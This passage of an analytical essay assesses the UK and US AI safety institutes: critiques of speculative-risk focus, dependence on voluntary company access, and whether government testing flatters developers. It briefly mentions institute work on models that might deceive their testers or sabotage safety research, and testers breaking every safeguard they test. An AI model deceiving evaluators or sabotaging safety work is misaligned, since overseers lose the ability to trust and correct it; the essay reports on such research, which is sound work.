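Critics of Christiano's appointment worried that people who expected a catastrophe would steer a government institute towards speculative risks. A newer version of this argument appeared in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), published two days before Anthropic's shares were due to begin trading. The article called recursive self-improvement a "speculative concept" and connected it to the AI boom, in which companies benefit when investors believe that an intelligence explosion is coming.

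Salvaggio's examples were about companies and evaluators, not the two government institutes, but the argument applies to part of the UK institute's letter. The figures on how much research AI now does at OpenAI and Anthropic came from the companies. Outside checks have limits too. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI assistance. But Anthropic had commissioned the report and redacted the evidence METR found most useful.

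However, AI systems already do a large share of the work of building new ones, so "speculative" is too strong for much of this. It is still uncertain whether they will be able to do all of it, and how much that would speed up the work. The institute's directors said so in their letter.

Much of the institute's other work concerns harms that are already happening. Burnham said organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Research on hacking is useful to the victims of such attacks whether or not anyone loses control of AI. The institute also studies fraud, persuasion and emotional dependence on chatbots.

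The critics have a stronger case on discrimination and work. The institute did drop bias as a topic, although a minister made that decision official and it is unclear how far the safety researchers wanted it. In September 2026, Byrne complained to de Zoete that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to a meeting request, and had then offered a date when Parliament wasn't sitting (Byrne 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The committee wanted evidence for an inquiry into AI and the future of the workforce. The delay might have been ordinary disorganisation, since the government had just moved the institute to another department, but it gave Parliament a reason to wonder how much the institute cared about jobs.

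The evidence supports the narrow complaint that the government's best AI testers no longer look for bias. It does not show that the hires took attention from present harms across government, because nobody seems to have identified a programme on discrimination or employment that lost money or staff to the institute.

### Do the institutes depend too much on companies?

*Check Before Launch*, a paper from the Washington think tank Third Way, argued that developers "can walk away at any time" from voluntary testing, and that governments wouldn't accept this in other dangerous industries. Third Way called for compulsory testing of the most powerful models, with no public release for any that fail. It also considered the US institute's budget too small for reliable testing, putting it at $15 million, 50% more than the figure from ABC News.

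Defenders can point to what voluntary agreements have achieved. Narayan called the UK's access to unreleased models "really, really unique" and said only the US had anything similar. Companies have let the institutes switch off safeguards and read models' full reasoning. A law could force a company to hand over a model, but it would be harder to force its engineers to help the testers, who learn a lot from them. A British law would also have limited reach over companies based in California, though the government could make testing a condition of selling to British customers.

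These are good reasons to keep relations friendly, but they don't address the critics' main point. The institutes have no leverage when they need it most, which is when a company wants to release a model that the testers think is dangerous. A legal duty to the UK would also have given companies a reason to refuse when the White House asked them to withhold models from the institute in September 2026.

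The dependence might also make testers more timid. The UK institute has published unflattering findings about Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and kept its agreements with both, which suggests that its staff aren't very afraid of offending them. But outsiders can't easily tell whether it softened some reports or chose not to write others.

### Does government testing make companies look safer than they are?

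A company benefits from being able to say that a government has tested its model. Customers may assume that the model passed, although neither institute awards a pass. The Lords exchange about Fable 5 illustrates the problem. A minister can truthfully say that the institute tested a model before launch, and many listeners will be reassured without learning what the testers found or whether the company acted on it.

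The UK institute's record is fairly good evidence that it doesn't simply endorse AI companies. It reports that it can break every safeguard it tests, and its directors have told the Prime Minister that current safety techniques may not be enough.

This criticism applies more to the US institute, which has published no full report on an American model since 2024. So American companies get credit for cooperating with the government while the public learns almost nothing about how their models performed.

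Both institutes could reduce the problem with little effort by publishing, for each model they test, how much time and access they had, whether they found serious weaknesses, and whether the developer fixed them before release. They could do this without revealing how to misuse the model. Burnham's principle of independent verification might lead to such disclosures, but only if companies agree to them or the law requires them.

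### What would governments have done without them?

Some of what the institutes have done would probably have happened without the safety researchers. The UK government created the taskforce, and Sunak obtained the companies' promises of access, before any of them arrived. Burnham credited Sunak with establishing the institute. In the US, Biden's executive order set out much of the work before Christiano arrived.

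Governments would still have needed someone to do the testing. They could have relied on the companies' own results, which would have been fast and cheap, but nobody would have caught what the companies missed. They could have hired consultants or machine learning academics, who would have had to learn on the job which dangers to test for. Or they could have given the work to intelligence agencies, as the Trump administration partly tried to do in June 2026 with an order that covered only hacking.

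The hires seem to have made the most difference to work on whether a model might deceive its testers or sabotage safety research, which few people outside the safety community were studying. Without researchers such as Irving, the UK institute would probably have begun this work later, if at all. Governments would probably have tested for hacking and biological weapons risks eventually, because intelligence agencies already cared about both. The US institute, which had fewer researchers from the safety community and far less money, has no comparable public programme on alignment, although the change of president makes the two countries hard to compare.

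Burnham might have heard similar warnings without the institute, since he said the companies themselves had told him intervention was needed. But the companies had products to sell and shares to list, and without the institute his officials would have found it much harder to judge whether to believe them.
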